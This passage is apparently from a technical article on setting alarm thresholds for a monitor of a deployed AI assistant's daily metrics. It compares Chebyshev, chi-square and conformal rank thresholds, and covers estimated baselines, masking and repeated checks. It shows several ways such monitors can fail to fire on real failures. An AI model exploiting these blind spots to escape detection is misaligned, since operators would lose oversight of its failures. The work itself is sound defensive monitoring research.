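Some metrics cannot deviate far enough to reach the Chebyshev threshold. Suppose the operator also gives the assistant five tests every night, each with 100 new questions, and the assistant normally answers each question correctly with probability 0.5, independently of the others. Each pass rate has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.05. Since a pass rate lies between 0 and 1, it cannot be more than ten standard deviations from its mean. The five rates are uncorrelated, so D² is the sum of their squared standardised values and cannot exceed 5 × 10² = 500.

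If the assistant failed every question on all five tests, D² would exactly equal the Chebyshev threshold for a 1% target. The monitor would not raise an alarm, because it does so only above the threshold. With the chi-square threshold, a rise or fall of 20 points on a single test would trigger an alarm, because it makes D² at least 16.

Adding more metrics of the same kind wouldn't help. When the metrics are uncorrelated, D² exceeds N/α only if the squared standardised values average more than 1/α. If no metric can deviate by more than 1/√α standard deviations, which is 10 for a 1% target and 4.5 for a 5% target, the alarm is impossible for any N. For tests with a normal pass rate of 0.5, each test needs more than 1/α questions for an alarm to be possible. If only one of the five tests is affected, even a pass rate of zero gives D² of about 100 with 100 questions. At the 1% target, that test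 would need roughly 500 questions for its complete failure to trigger an alarm.

Correlation can make this worse. If the five pass rates had the same means and standard deviations but correlations of 0.8, a fall to zero on all five would give a D² of only 119, because D² gives less weight to joint changes when the metrics normally rise and fall together.

The incident indicators of the previous section can have the same problem. The incidents there were so rare that a single one was enough for a Chebyshev alarm. Suppose instead that each of the five has a probability of 0.02. An indicator then adds 0.98/0.02 = 49 to D² when its incident occurs and about 0.02 when it doesn't. D² is about 49 with one incident, 98 with two, and 245 if all five occur on the same day, so it can never reach the Chebyshev threshold of 500.

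The chi-square threshold of 15.09, by contrast, is too low. A single incident exceeds it, so the monitor raises an alarm on 1 − 0.98⁵ = 9.6% of normal days, almost ten times the target rate. If each metric's daily incident probability is 0.06, one incident still gives a D² of 15.9, and the false-alarm rate is 27%. Independent metrics can therefore come fairly close to the threshold's worst-case false-alarm rate of 33%.

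For incidents with a probability of 0.02, a threshold of 60 would suit the operator much better than either of these. The monitor would raise an alarm only when at least two incidents coincide, which happens on 0.38% of normal days. But to find this threshold, the operator must know more about the metrics than their mean and covariance.

An operator can check in advance whether a Chebyshev alarm is possible by calculating the largest D² that the metrics allow. For independent indicators with equal probabilities, the alarm is possible only if that probability is below α/(1 + α), or 1/101 for a 1% target. At a probability of 0.005, three incidents must occur on the same day to trigger the alarm. The tool-failure rate does not have this problem, because a rate of 100% would be 194 standard deviations above its mean.

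### When averaging makes the chi-square threshold accurate

The argument for the chi-square threshold relies on the central limit theorem. The assistant's daily rates are nearly normal when they average over many independent conversations, even if each conversation's outcome is just a yes or a no. The distribution of D² therefore approaches the chi-square distribution as the number of conversations, n, grows.

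The error in the false-alarm rate generally shrinks like 1/√n for a limit on one side of a single metric. For D² it shrinks faster, like 1/n with five or more metrics and like n^(−N/(N+1)) with two to four. These rates come from results by Esseen and by Götze and Zaitsev, which Fang, Liu and Shao (2021) extend in *Cramér-type Moderate Deviation for Quadratic Forms with a Fast Rate*. A skewed metric crosses one limit more often than a normal metric would and the other less often. The error shrinks faster for D² because it counts deviations on both sides equally, so the leading errors cancel.

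These results contain unknown constants, so they don't tell the operator how many conversations are enough. Zhilova (2026), in *Sharp and explicit Berry–Esseen inequalities over convex sets*, proved a bound with explicit numbers. For two or more metrics, the error is at most

14.81 × √(M₄/n),

where M₄ is the average of D⁴ for a single conversation. The bound covers every convex region, including the ellipsoid in which the monitor stays silent, and it allows any dependence among the metrics within a conversation.

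M₄ is never less than N², which is 25 for five metrics. The bound therefore requires at least 55 million conversations a day to guarantee an error of at most one percentage point. Rare events make M₄ much larger. For five independent yes-or-no metrics that each have a probability of 0.001, M₄ is about 5,000, and the bound requires 11 billion conversations. The actual error for an ellipsoid is probably far smaller, because Zhilova's bound also has to hold for much less favourable regions. But an ordinary service has too few conversations for its operator to replace the Chebyshev guarantee with this one, so the operator has to rely on calculations for the metrics in question.

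Such calculations are easy for a single rate. Emura and Lin (2013), in *A comparison of normal approximation rules for attribute control charts*, tested five textbook rules for deciding when a count of defects is close enough to normally distributed. They set limits three standard deviations from the mean, where the nominal false-alarm rate is 0.27%, and calculated the true false-alarm rate for 480 combinations of sample size (10 to 800) and defect rate (1% to 20%).

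The most popular rule requires an expected count of at least five defects and at least five non-defects. It allowed errors of up to 0.30 percentage points, more than the nominal rate. Emura and Lin recommend an expected count of at least 15, or at least 10 if the defect rate is 10% or more, but the error can still reach 0.16 points. So the expected number of events matters more than the number of conversations. Argoti and Carrión, in *A heuristic method for obtaining quasi ARL-unbiased p-Charts*, also warn that false-alarm rates are often far from nominal for defect rates below about 20%, even with large samples.

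Tool failures and complaints are common enough to satisfy this rule. With 10,000 conversations a day, a 1% complaint rate means 100 complaints. A 3% tool-failure rate means at least 300 failures if the assistant makes at least one tool call per conversation. Harmful outputs, with an expected count of 10, are too rare to satisfy the rule.

### Rare events and very small target rates

A distribution can be close to normal near its centre and still have a much heavier tail. The absolute error in the false-alarm rate may then be tiny but still exceed the target rate. *Martingale central limit theorems in p-Wasserstein distance* (2026) restates the classical result that, for a one-sided limit at x standard deviations, the relative error in the tail probability grows like (1 + x³)/√n. Fang and colleagues proved that the relative error for D includes a term that grows like x⁶/n. In both cases the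 normal approximation is reliable only for thresholds well below n^(1/6), which is about 4.6 for 10,000 conversations.

For five metrics, lowering the target from 1% to 0.01% moves the chi-square threshold from 3.9 to 5.1 units of distance. This increases x⁶ fivefold, so the operator needs about five times as many conversations to keep that term the same.

The table gives an exact calculation for the assistant's harmful outputs, which shows how quickly the approximation becomes inaccurate. It assumes that the operator monitors only this metric and that the assistant has 10,000 independent conversations a day, with 10 harmful outputs expected.

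| Target rate | Counts that raise an alarm | Actual false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 or fewer, 19 or more | 0.77% |
| 0.01% | 23 or more | 0.029% |
| 0.0001% | 26 or more | 0.0017% |

In this case, the target false-alarm rate α alone determines whether the chi-square approximation is acceptable. The threshold is adequate at α = 1%, but the actual false-alarm rate is about three times the target at 0.01% and about 17 times the target at one in a million.

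If the events are rarer still, the approximation fails even at a target false-alarm rate of 1%. Suppose the operator adds a metric for severe incidents, such as an answer that leads a customer to physical harm, and these occur in five out of a million conversations. The expected count is 0.05 a day, so an incident occurs on about one day in 20. A single incident is 4.2 standard deviations above the mean and adds 18 to D². With five uncorrelated metrics including this one, every day with an incident exceeds the 1% chi-square threshold, so the false-alarm rate is at least 4.9%. The approximation fails even though the average is taken over 10,000 conversations, because nearly all of them contribute a zero.

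(Whether the operator would call such an alarm false is another matter. An operator who wants to hear about every severe incident should have staff review each one, and doesn't need a joint test for that.)

The Chebyshev threshold has the opposite problem with the same metric. It usually misses five severe incidents in one day, which would normally happen about once in 400 million days. Five incidents add 490 to D², so the monitor raises an alarm only if the other four metrics contribute the remaining 10, which they do on about 4% of days. An alarm is certain only if there are at least six incidents.

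Geneticists have had the same problem on a large scale. In *Type I error rates of rare single nucleotide variants are inflated*, Schwantes-An, Sung and colleagues (2016) tested 313,340 genetic variants for links with several traits, including simulated traits with no genetic cause. With skewed traits, rare variants produced too many false positives, and the excess grew as the variants became rarer. *Above and beyond state-of-the-art approaches to investigate sequence data*, a summary of a workshop that included this work, adds that the excess also grew as the significance threshold (the counterpart of α) shrank. There was no excess with the simulated trait that was normally distributed.

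These were regression tests on single variants, so the size of the effect doesn't apply to a joint monitor, but the two causes are the same. One remedy in genetics is a saddlepoint approximation, which calculates tail probabilities from more of the distribution than its mean and variance. In *Computationally efficient meta-analysis of gene-based tests using summary statistics*, it helped control false positives for yes-or-no traits with far fewer cases than controls. An operator who knows the distribution of the daily counts could use a similar correction.

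### Whether the cost is worth paying

The best argument for the Chebyshev threshold is that operators often do not know how thick the tails of their data are. *Setting the threshold for high throughput detectors* (2017) found that computer-network data had much thicker tails than assumed by the model behind a Mahalanobis-distance detector that other researchers had applied to it. The tails of a deployed AI system's metrics may be no easier to predict. NIST, the US standards agency, says deployed AI systems have properties that introduce variability and show up in unpredictable ways, and gives this as a reason to monitor them after deployment.

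Thick tails matter most when an alarm has drastic consequences. If an alarm automatically takes the assistant offline, every false alarm leaves all customers without service. With the chi-square threshold, this could happen on a third of normal days in the worst case. An operator may therefore reasonably accept a monitor that reacts only to very large deviations.

With the Chebyshev threshold, however, the monitor may miss the failures the operator installed it to catch. Suppose a failure that shifts the metrics by 10 units occurs on one day in 1,000. The chi-square threshold catches nearly all such failures, and the Chebyshev threshold catches almost none. If the metrics are normally distributed, the chi-square threshold produces ten false alarms for each failure it catches, so it is the better choice if a missed failure is worse than ten false alarms. Under the worst-case distribution,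 it produces about 330 false alarms per failure caught.

If investigating a false alarm takes one morning of staff time, 330 of them take about 165 working days. A failure in which the assistant gives thousands of customers dangerous advice could easily do more harm than losing that time. If each false alarm interrupts the service for a day, few failures would justify 330 of them. This calculation slightly overstates the case for the chi-square threshold, because staff who get an alarm every third day will probably stop investigating them properly.

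The operator can also tell more easily that the lower threshold is too low than that the higher one is too high. If a monitor that should raise a false alarm on 1% of days does so on 33%, the operator sees about ten in the first month and can then raise the threshold. But a monitor that misses failures looks the same as one on a system that has none. At a target rate of 1%, this difference favours starting with the lower threshold.

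At much smaller target rates the operator loses this advantage. Nobody can check a false-alarm rate of 0.01% from daily readings, because false alarms would occur only once every 27 years on average. The operator has to trust either the normal approximation, where it is least accurate, or the Chebyshev bound, which at that rate requires a distance of 224.

An operator can avoid part of the dilemma by using both thresholds. Staff would review every day on which D² exceeds 15.09, and the assistant would shut down automatically only when D² exceeds 500. The Chebyshev guarantee would then cover the automatic shutdowns, and any extra false alarms from the less certain chi-square threshold would waste only the reviewers' time.

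## When the mean and covariance are estimated from past data

The operator of a new service has only the average and covariance matrix of m past readings, not the true mean and covariance. These estimates are imprecise when m is small, and even a long record can lack a rare but normal kind of day.

### The bound with a wrong baseline

Let μ̂ and Σ̂ be the mean and covariance that the monitor uses, and μ and Σ the true ones. The monitor calculates

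D̂² = (x − μ̂)ᵀ Σ̂⁻¹ (x − μ̂).

To find its average on normal days, we can write x − μ̂ as (x − μ) + (μ − μ̂). The first part averages zero, so the cross terms disappear. The first part then contributes the trace of Σ̂⁻¹Σ, and the second contributes a constant. Markov's inequality gives

P(D̂ ≥ t) ≤ [tr(Σ̂⁻¹Σ) + (μ − μ̂)ᵀ Σ̂⁻¹ (μ − μ̂)] / t².

With the right baseline, the trace is N, the second term is zero, and we are back at N/t².

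The trace can be far above N even if the operator estimates every metric's variance correctly. Suppose tool failures and complaints have a true correlation of 0.8, but the operator estimates it as 0.95. In standardised units, the sum of the two metrics has a true variance of 3.6 and an estimated variance of 3.9, and this overestimate doesn't weaken the guarantee. But the difference between them has a true variance of 0.4 and an estimated variance of only 0.1. The trace is therefore 3.6/3.9 + 0.4/0.1 = 4.9 instead of 2, so a threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate guarantees only that the rate is at most 2.5%. Csiszár and colleagues show that some distribution attains this bound whenever the estimated mean is correct and the bound is below 1.

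An error in the mean is less serious than the formula suggests. With five metrics, the right covariance, a threshold of 500 and an assumed mean δ = 5 units of distance from the true one, the bound of (N + δ²)/t² is 6%. Csiszár and colleagues also prove a sharper bound,

N / (N + (t − δ)²),

which holds when N is at most δ(t − δ) and gives 1.6% in this case. Once the true mean lies outside the ellipsoid in which the monitor stays silent, no bound below 100% exists.

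Underestimating a variance is the more dangerous mistake, and rare events make it likely. Suppose the tool-failure rate has a mean of 3% and a standard deviation of 0.3 points on most days, but on 2% of days a supplier has an outage and the rate is 10%. These outages are part of normal operation, and they raise the true mean to 3.14% and the true variance from 0.09 to 1.05. With the true values, an outage adds about 45 to D², far too little to trigger a Chebyshev alarm.

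Suppose the operator estimates the baseline from 100 days that happen to include no outage, which has a probability of 13% if outages are independent. The estimated variance is about 0.09, and the true variance is nearly twelve times larger. An outage then adds (7/0.3)² = 544 to D̂², so the monitor raises an alarm on every outage day. The false-alarm rate is at least 2%, twice the target. If the other four metrics are uncorrelated with tool failures and the operator has the correct means and covariances for them, the formula gives a bound of 3.2%.

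For jointly normal metrics, the effect of estimation is known exactly. *Some Perspectives on Multivariate Outlier Detection* (Cerioli, Atkinson and Riani, 2011) states that D̂² for a new reading is distributed as N(m² − 1)/(m(m − N)) times an F variable with N and m − N degrees of freedom. With five metrics, the chi-square threshold of 15.1 is meant to give a false-alarm rate of 1%, but it gives about 5.6% when the baseline comes from 30 readings and 1.9% when it comes from 100. Raising the threshold to 23.1 for 30 readings, or to 16.9 for 100, restores the 1% rate. A correction that works for every distribution has to be much larger.

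### A threshold that allows for estimation

Saw, Yang and Mo found such a correction for a single metric in 1984, and Stellato, Van Parys and Goulart extended it to several in *Multivariate Chebyshev Inequality with Estimated Mean and Variance*. The operator takes the average of m past readings as μ̂ and their covariance matrix, with divisor m − 1, as Σ̂. If Σ̂ has an inverse, then for the next reading

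P(D̂ ≥ t) ≤ ⌊N(m + 1)(m² − 1 + mt²) / (m²t²)⌋ / (m + 1),

where the brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down to a whole number. Without the rounding, the bound is slightly looser but easier to read:

P(D̂ ≥ t) ≤ (N/t²) × (1 − 1/m²) + N/m.

The first term is almost the original bound, and the second is the price of estimation. As m grows, both forms approach N/t².

The theorem assumes that the readings are independent draws from one distribution, but the proof only requires the m + 1 readings to be exchangeable, which means that their joint distribution stays the same when their order changes. The metrics don't need a finite variance, because the proof compares the readings only with one another.

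The inequality can be used with as few as two past readings. Suppose an operator has recorded tool-failure rates of 2% and 3%. The probability that the next rate falls outside the range from 1% to 4% is then at most one third. This range extends beyond each reading by the gap between them. The bound applies to the probability averaged over all possible pairs of past readings, not to the probability given this particular pair. If the rates are normally distributed, the averaged probability is exactly one third, equal to the bound.

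With five metrics and a target of 1%, the inequality asks for much more. The table gives the thresholds for D̂².

| Past readings (m) | With rounding | Without rounding |
|---|---|---|
| 498 or fewer | none | none |
| 499 | 2,525 | none |
| 600 | 1,509 | 3,000 |
| 1,000 | 835 | 1,000 |
| 2,000 | 625 | 667 |
| 10,000 | 521 | 526 |
| True moments known | 500 | 500 |

The inequality gives a finite alarm threshold only if the operator has at least N/α − 1 past readings, where N is the number of metrics and α is the target false-alarm rate. Five metrics at a 1% target require 499 readings, or about 16 months of daily checks. Ten metrics at 1% require 999, and five metrics at 0.01% require 49,999, or about 137 years of daily checks.

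### How the proof works

The proof pools the current reading with the m past ones and treats all m + 1 alike. Let d be the Mahalanobis distance of a reading from the mean of all m + 1 readings, scaled by their joint covariance matrix with divisor m. The m + 1 values of d² add up to exactly Nm, whatever the readings are, by the same trace argument that gave D² an average of N.

So at most Nm/u of the readings can have a d² of u or more, and we can round this down because it bounds a count. If the readings are exchangeable, the current one is equally likely to be any of the m + 1, so the probability that its d² is at least u is at most ⌊Nm/u⌋/(m + 1).

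The monitor uses D̂, which leaves the current reading out of the estimates, so the last step is to convert one distance to the other. Including the current reading pulls the mean towards it and stretches the covariance matrix in its direction. Together, the two effects give

d² = m³D̂² / ((m + 1)(m² − 1 + mD̂²)).

d² increases with D̂², so D̂ is at least t exactly when d² is at least the value the formula gives for D̂² = t². Substituting this value for u gives the theorem.

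The conversion formula also explains the minimum of 499 readings. However large D̂² becomes, d² stays below m²/(m + 1). The d² values add up to Nm, so as many as N readings can be close to this ceiling at once. Even if the current reading is as far out as possible, the total therefore implies only that it is among the N farthest of the m + 1 readings, which gives a bound of N/(m + 1).

Suppose each of the five metrics barely varies except on days with its own kind of rare incident. If the baseline contains no incident of one kind, the estimated variance of that metric is close to zero, and the first such incident exceeds almost any threshold, so raising the threshold would not help. With 100 independent past readings and a daily probability of 1/101 for each kind, the probability that the next day has an incident of a kind missing from the baseline is 1.8%. For readings that are exchangeable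 but not independent, this probability can be as high as 5/101, or about 5%, which happens if exactly five of the 101 days, in random order, each have a different kind of incident.

### Monitors that include the current reading

Some monitors calculate the mean and covariance over a recent window that includes the current reading. The ceiling then applies directly to the distance they use. With m readings in the window and a covariance matrix with divisor m − 1,

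D² ≤ (m − 1)²/m.

Cerioli and colleagues give the identity D² = ((m − 1)²/m)(1 − R), where R is the determinant of the readings' scatter matrix without the reading in question, divided by the determinant with it. Because R is never negative, D² is at most (m − 1)²/m. With a single metric, this bound is Samuelson's inequality. As Jin and Benítez recall in *Some Generalizations and Probability Versions of Samuelson's Inequality*, it puts every value in a sample of m within √(m − 1) standard deviations of the sample mean, if the standard deviation has divisor m. *Bounds for the largest Mahalanobis distance* (2006) shows that samples of several metrics can also reach their upper bound.

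A window of 80 days caps D² at 78, so a monitor with five metrics and the Chebyshev threshold of 500 would never raise an alarm, even if every answer the assistant gave were harmful. The window needs at least 502 readings before D² can exceed that threshold. With 17 or fewer readings, D² cannot reach even the chi-square threshold of 15.1.

Statisticians have recommended unreachable thresholds before. Penny (1996) corrected the critical values then used to test for a single outlier, and gave an example with five laboratory measurements from each of ten patients. For a sample of this size the ceiling is 8.1, but the older formula gives a critical value of about 45 at the 5% level.

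The ceiling falls further when a failure lasts. If k readings in the window are identical, each has a D² of at most (m − 1)(m − k)/(mk). Suppose the assistant breaks down and produces the same abnormal figures every day. In a window of 80 days, D² is at most 78 on the first day of the failure, 38.5 on the second, 25.3 on the third, 18.8 on the fourth and 14.8 on the fifth. From the fifth day on, the chi-square threshold no longer detects the failure either. The outliers distort the mean and covariance so much that they no longer stand out, an effect statisticians call masking.

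Leaving the current reading out of the estimates removes the ceiling, but earlier days of the same failure can still mask it. Robust estimates of the mean and covariance can help because they give outlying readings little or no weight. However, Cerioli and colleagues warn that the exact distribution of the resulting distances is unknown, and that the chi-square approximation can be very poor even in moderately large samples. An operator who uses robust estimates therefore needs another way to set the threshold.

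### Rank thresholds

The operator can set the threshold using the distances of past normal days. This is the idea behind conformal prediction, a family of methods that judge a new observation by its rank among earlier ones. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) applies it to outlier detection in a form called split-conformal. More recent work, such as *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization* (2026), still starts from that method.

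For the assistant, the procedure would be as follows:

1. Divide the past normal readings into two groups.
2. Estimate the mean and covariance from the first group only.
3. With these estimates, calculate the distance D̂ of each reading in the second group, called the calibration readings. Let c be their number.
4. Each day, calculate D̂ for the new reading and count the calibration readings that are at least as far out. Add one to this count and divide by c + 1. The result is the p-value.
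5. Raise an alarm if the p-value is at most α.

If the new day is normal, its distance is exchangeable with the c calibration distances, so each of the c + 1 ranks is equally likely. The new distance is therefore the largest with probability 1/(c + 1), and in general the false-alarm rate is at most α. Ties can only lower this rate. The bound holds even if the estimates from the first group are poor, because the procedure uses the same estimates to compute the new distance and the calibration distances. It also holds if the operator replaces D̂ with any other score used in the same way, including a distance based on robust estimates.

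The smallest possible p-value is 1/(c + 1), so a target rate of 1% requires at least 99 calibration readings. The threshold is the largest calibration distance with exactly 99 readings, and the tenth-largest with 1,000. The minimum of 99 doesn't depend on the number of metrics, but with more metrics the first group has to be larger to give a usable covariance matrix. If the first group has 100 readings, the operator could start after 199 days. The finite-sample Chebyshev inequality still gives no threshold at that point.

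The rank threshold can also be far lower than the finite-sample Chebyshev threshold of 835. If the metrics are jointly normal and the first group is large, the rank threshold for D̂² with 1,000 calibration readings will be near the chi-square value of 15.1. The previous section's monitor detected a shift of 4 units on 74% of days with a threshold of 15.1, but it would almost never detect that shift with a threshold of 835.

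The rank threshold adjusts to the metrics' distribution when they are not normal. For the previous section's five indicators of independent incidents, each with a daily probability of 0.02, a suitable threshold was one that only days with two or more incidents exceed. The operator could not find it from the mean and covariance alone, but can find it from the ranks. Among 1,000 calibration days, about four have two or more incidents and about 96 have at least one. If the operator's estimated mean and covariance are accurate, a new day with two incidents therefore gets a p-value of about 0.5% and triggers an alarm, while a day with one incident gets nearly 10% and does not.

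A small calibration set limits what an operator can guarantee. Ho, Ginting and colleagues (2026), in *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection*, built a monitor for a robot that reads industrial gauges, and tried the Mahalanobis distance as one of several scores. They set one threshold from 45 videos of successful readings and another from 37 videos of known failures. Even if the calibration videos and later ones were perfectly exchangeable, sets of this size could not guarantee rates below 1/46 and 1/38, or 2.2% and 2.6%. Ho and colleagues do not rely on the guarantee, because they could not assume exchangeability.

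Undetected failures among the calibration readings cause the opposite problem. With 99 readings and a 1% target, the threshold is the largest distance, so one bad day that the operator took for a normal one can raise it so high that the monitor detects almost nothing. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) studies how conformal p-values behave when the reference data contain outliers. A larger calibration set helps somewhat. With 1,000 readings, a single mislabelled day only moves the threshold from the tenth-largest normal distance to the ninth-largest.

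### How far the actual rate can be from the target

The guarantee of a rank threshold holds on average over all the calibration sets the operator might have collected. The operator has only one, and the threshold it gives may be too low or too high. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) makes the same distinction for prediction sets. The standard guarantee controls only the mean of the actual coverage rate across calibration sets, while the tail of that rate's distribution determines how often a calibration set gives coverage that is too low.

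If the readings are independent and their distances have a continuous distribution, the actual false-alarm rate, given the calibration set, follows the Beta distribution with parameters ℓ and c + 1 − ℓ, where ℓ is α(c + 1) rounded down. This is a result of Vovk's that Bates and colleagues restate. The mean of the distribution is ℓ/(c + 1). With 99 calibration readings and a 1% target, the standard deviation is about one percentage point, and the actual rate has a 13.5% chance of exceeding 2%. With 1,000 readings, the standard deviation is about 0.3 points, and the rate has about a 7% chance of exceeding 1.5%. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the variance as α(1 − α)/(c + 2), so halving the standard deviation takes about four times as many readings.

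The operator can also ask for a guarantee that holds for most calibration sets. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, derives it from the binomial distribution. For a threshold at the ℓ-th largest distance, the actual rate exceeds α with probability at most

P(B ≤ ℓ − 1),

where B is the number of successes in c independent trials, each with probability α. With ℓ = 1, this is (1 − α)^c. To be 95% sure that the actual rate is at most 1%, the operator therefore needs 299 calibration readings and a threshold at the largest distance. With 1,000 readings, the fifth-largest distance is enough. A simpler formula in the same paper, based on Hoeffding's inequality, would call for about 15,000 readings, so the exact calculation is well worth doing.

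These figures hold for a target rate fixed in advance. Bates and colleagues adjust the p-values so that, with a chosen probability, they are valid for the particular calibration set at all target rates at once. The operator can then change the target later. With 1,000 calibration readings and 90% confidence, the adjustment raises the smallest possible p-value from about 0.001 to 0.0046.

An unlucky calibration set affects every later day, which matters if the operator combines several days into one test. Bates and colleagues calculated the effect for Fisher's method, a standard way of combining p-values. With c calibration readings, the p-values of any two normal days have a correlation of only 1/(c + 2), but the combined effect of these correlations grows with the number of days. If the operator combines three times as many days as there are calibration readings, and the calibration set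 is large, a test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% has an actual rate of 20.5%.

The finite-sample Chebyshev inequality has the same limitation because it also averages over baselines. In the example with the supplier's outages, the operator whose 100 days included no outages had a false-alarm rate of at least 2% with a threshold of 500. With a threshold of 835, an outage would usually not trigger an alarm, because it adds only 544 to D̂², but slightly larger outages would trigger alarms again.

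### The rank test catches everything that the Chebyshev test catches

*Full-conformal novelty detection* (2025) points out that splitting the past readings leaves less data for learning what is normal and makes the result depend on a random division. The full-conformal version avoids both problems. The operator pools the current reading with all m past ones and calculates the distance d of each from their common mean, using their common covariance. The p-value is the share of the m + 1 readings, counting the current one, whose distance is at least as large as the current one's. As before, the false-alarm rate is at most α if the readings are exchangeable.

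These are the same distances d as in the proof of the finite-sample Chebyshev inequality. Suppose the Chebyshev test raises an alarm. Its threshold t corresponds to a value u of d² for which ⌊Nm/u⌋/(m + 1) is at most α, and the current reading has a d² of at least u. Because all the d² add up to Nm, at most ⌊Nm/u⌋ readings can have a d² as large as the current one's. The current reading's p-value is therefore at most α, so the rank test also raises an alarm.

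For example, with 1,000 past readings and five metrics, the Chebyshev threshold of 835 for D̂² corresponds to a d² of about 455. The d² values add up to 5,000, so at most ten of the 1,001 readings can be that far out, and the p-value is at most 10/1,001, which is below 1%. The rank test uses the actual number of such readings, which is usually far smaller than the ten that the Chebyshev test has to assume.

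Both tests require only that the readings be exchangeable, and both guarantee a false-alarm rate of at most α. The rank test detects at least as many failures and can start with 99 past readings instead of 499. Some of its extra alarms will be false, but the guarantee already allows for them. An operator who has the past readings has no statistical reason to prefer the finite-sample Chebyshev test. If unusual days come in clusters or an update changes the baseline, the readings are no longer exchangeable and neither guarantee holds.

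The full-conformal test still has a weakness when there are few past readings. With 99, the current reading must be farther out than all of them to raise an alarm. If one past day had an incident that never recurred, in a metric that otherwise hardly varies, that day's d² is almost at the ceiling of 98, and a new failure may not be able to exceed it. More past readings solve this, because the current one then needs only to be among the farthest 1%.

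### The same comparison within conformal prediction

Researchers on conformal prediction have faced the same choice between ranks and Markov's inequality. The method based on Markov's inequality uses an e-value, a non-negative quantity whose expected value is at most 1 when nothing is wrong, so it then reaches 1/α with probability at most α. *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2025) uses the new observation's score divided by the average of all the scores, including the new one. If the score is d², this average is always Nm/(m + 1), and the resulting test is exactly the finite-sample Chebyshev test without rounding.

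In the 1990s, Gammerman, Vapnik and Vovk used e-values in the forerunner of conformal prediction, but ranks later replaced the e-values. Vovk writes in *Cross-conformal e-prediction* (2020) that ranks have "important advantages over conformal e-prediction without obvious disadvantages". One advantage is that the guarantee with ranks is simply a limit on the probability of an error.

An operator who wants a Chebyshev-type threshold anyway can lower it by splitting the past readings into two groups. The first group provides the estimates of the mean and covariance used to compute the score, D̂², and the second is used for calibration. The monitor raises an alarm when the new D̂² is at least 1/α times the average over the calibration readings and the new one. With 1,000 calibration readings whose average D̂² is 5 and a 1% target, the threshold is 555, compared with 1,000 for the unsplit version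 without rounding. The threshold is lower because it has to allow for error only in the average score, not in a whole covariance matrix. A rank test on the same calibration readings still raises every alarm that this test does, because no more than 1% of the scores can be at least 100 times their average.

The average of several e-values is again an e-value, whereas the average of several p-values must be doubled to remain valid, as Vovk (2020) explains. An operator could therefore split the past readings in several ways and average the resulting e-values, so that the alarm depends less on one random division. Gauthier and colleagues also multiply e-values from successive batches of data, which helps with continuous monitoring. Markov's inequality is therefore still used in this field, and *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) lists several recent examples.

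### Where the Chebyshev threshold keeps a use

The argument for ranks assumes that the operator has past readings. If the mean and covariance follow from the system's design, the original Chebyshev threshold needs no past readings and has no estimation error.

Suppose the company runs five copies of the assistant and divides 10,000 conversations a day among them using a hash function, which maps each conversation's identifier to a number from 1 to 5. Some hash functions guarantee that each copy is equally likely and that the assignments of any two conversations are independent, but not necessarily those of three or more. These properties determine that each copy's daily count has a mean of 2,000 and a variance of 1,600, and that each pair of counts has a covariance of −400. The rest of the distribution is unknown, so the chi-square threshold isn't justified.

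The five counts always add up to 10,000, so only four can vary freely, and the Chebyshev threshold for a 1% target is 400. D² is the sum of the squared deviations from 2,000, divided by 2,000. If one copy fails and the other four take over its conversations equally, D² is 2,500 and the monitor raises an alarm. The Chebyshev threshold works well here because the failure changes the counts far more than normal variation does. It can also be used from the first day, even with a target of 0.01%, for which a rank threshold needs 9,999 past readings, or 27 years of daily checks.

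In the other case, the operator has kept only summary statistics. For privacy reasons, a company may delete its logs and daily figures after a month and store only the number of readings, the five means and the fifteen variances and covariances. It then cannot rank the individual distances, because they are gone. If the summary covers at least 499 readings and the readings are exchangeable, the finite-sample Chebyshev inequality still gives a valid threshold for a 1% false-alarm target.

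Such an operator does not have to rely on it for long. The stored mean and covariance can serve as the estimates in the split-conformal procedure, and the monitor already calculates D̂ every day. Saving this one number on each normal day reveals almost nothing about any customer, and after little more than three months the operator has the 99 calibration distances for a rank threshold.

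## Repeated checks, dependence over time and changing baselines

The thresholds given so far limit the false-alarm rate of a single check. The assistant's operator runs 365 checks a year, and the readings on consecutive days may depend on each other.

### From one check to a year of checks

With a target rate of 1%, the bound allows an average of 3.65 false alarms over a year of daily checks. This holds whether or not the days are independent, because averages add. GLIDE's *Monitors*, a documentation page for a software library for evaluating AI systems, gives the chance of at least one false alarm in n independent checks as 1 − (1 − α)^n, where α is the false-alarm rate of each check. For α = 1% and 365 checks, this is 97.4%.

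Suppose an alarm takes the assistant offline, so the operator accepts only a 5% chance of any false alarm in the year. By the union bound, a false-alarm rate of 0.05/365, or 0.0137%, per check is low enough. The Chebyshev threshold for D² is then 5 × 365/0.05 = 36,500, or a distance D of 191. If the metrics are jointly normal, a threshold of about 25 for D² gives the same guarantee.

With an alarm threshold at a distance of 191, the monitor is nearly useless. If tool failures are uncorrelated with the other metrics and nothing else changes, 98.5% of tool calls must fail before it raises an alarm. If the guarantee covered 13 months instead of 12, even a failure rate of 100% would not be enough. The union bound makes the threshold only slightly higher than the guarantee requires, because the chance of a false alarm during the year is still 4.9% if the days are independent and follow the worst-case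 distribution.

No fixed threshold can give such a guarantee for an unlimited time, because any constant false-alarm rate above zero eventually produces a false alarm if the checks are independent. The operator could instead raise the threshold every day, allowing check number n a false-alarm rate of 0.05/(n(n + 1)). This keeps the total at 5% forever, but by day 365 the Chebyshev threshold for D² is 13.4 million, compared with 38 under normality.

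### Run length

If the checks are independent and each raises a false alarm with probability p, the mean run length is 1/p. The bound keeps p at or below α, so the mean run length is at least 1/α, or 100 days for a 1% target. A few long runs pull this mean up, so when the rate is exactly 1%, half of all runs end within 69 days.

Without independence, the guaranteed mean is about half as long. The chance of a false alarm in the first n checks is at most nα, so the run length exceeds n with a probability of at least 1 − nα. The mean run length is the sum of these probabilities over n = 0, 1, 2 and so on. Adding up the terms until they reach zero gives

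mean run length ≥ (1/α + 1)/2,

which is 50.5 days for a 1% target. A maintenance job that upsets the metrics on every hundredth day attains this value. If the operator starts monitoring on a random day of the cycle, each day has a 1% chance of a false alarm, and the first one comes after 50.5 days on average.

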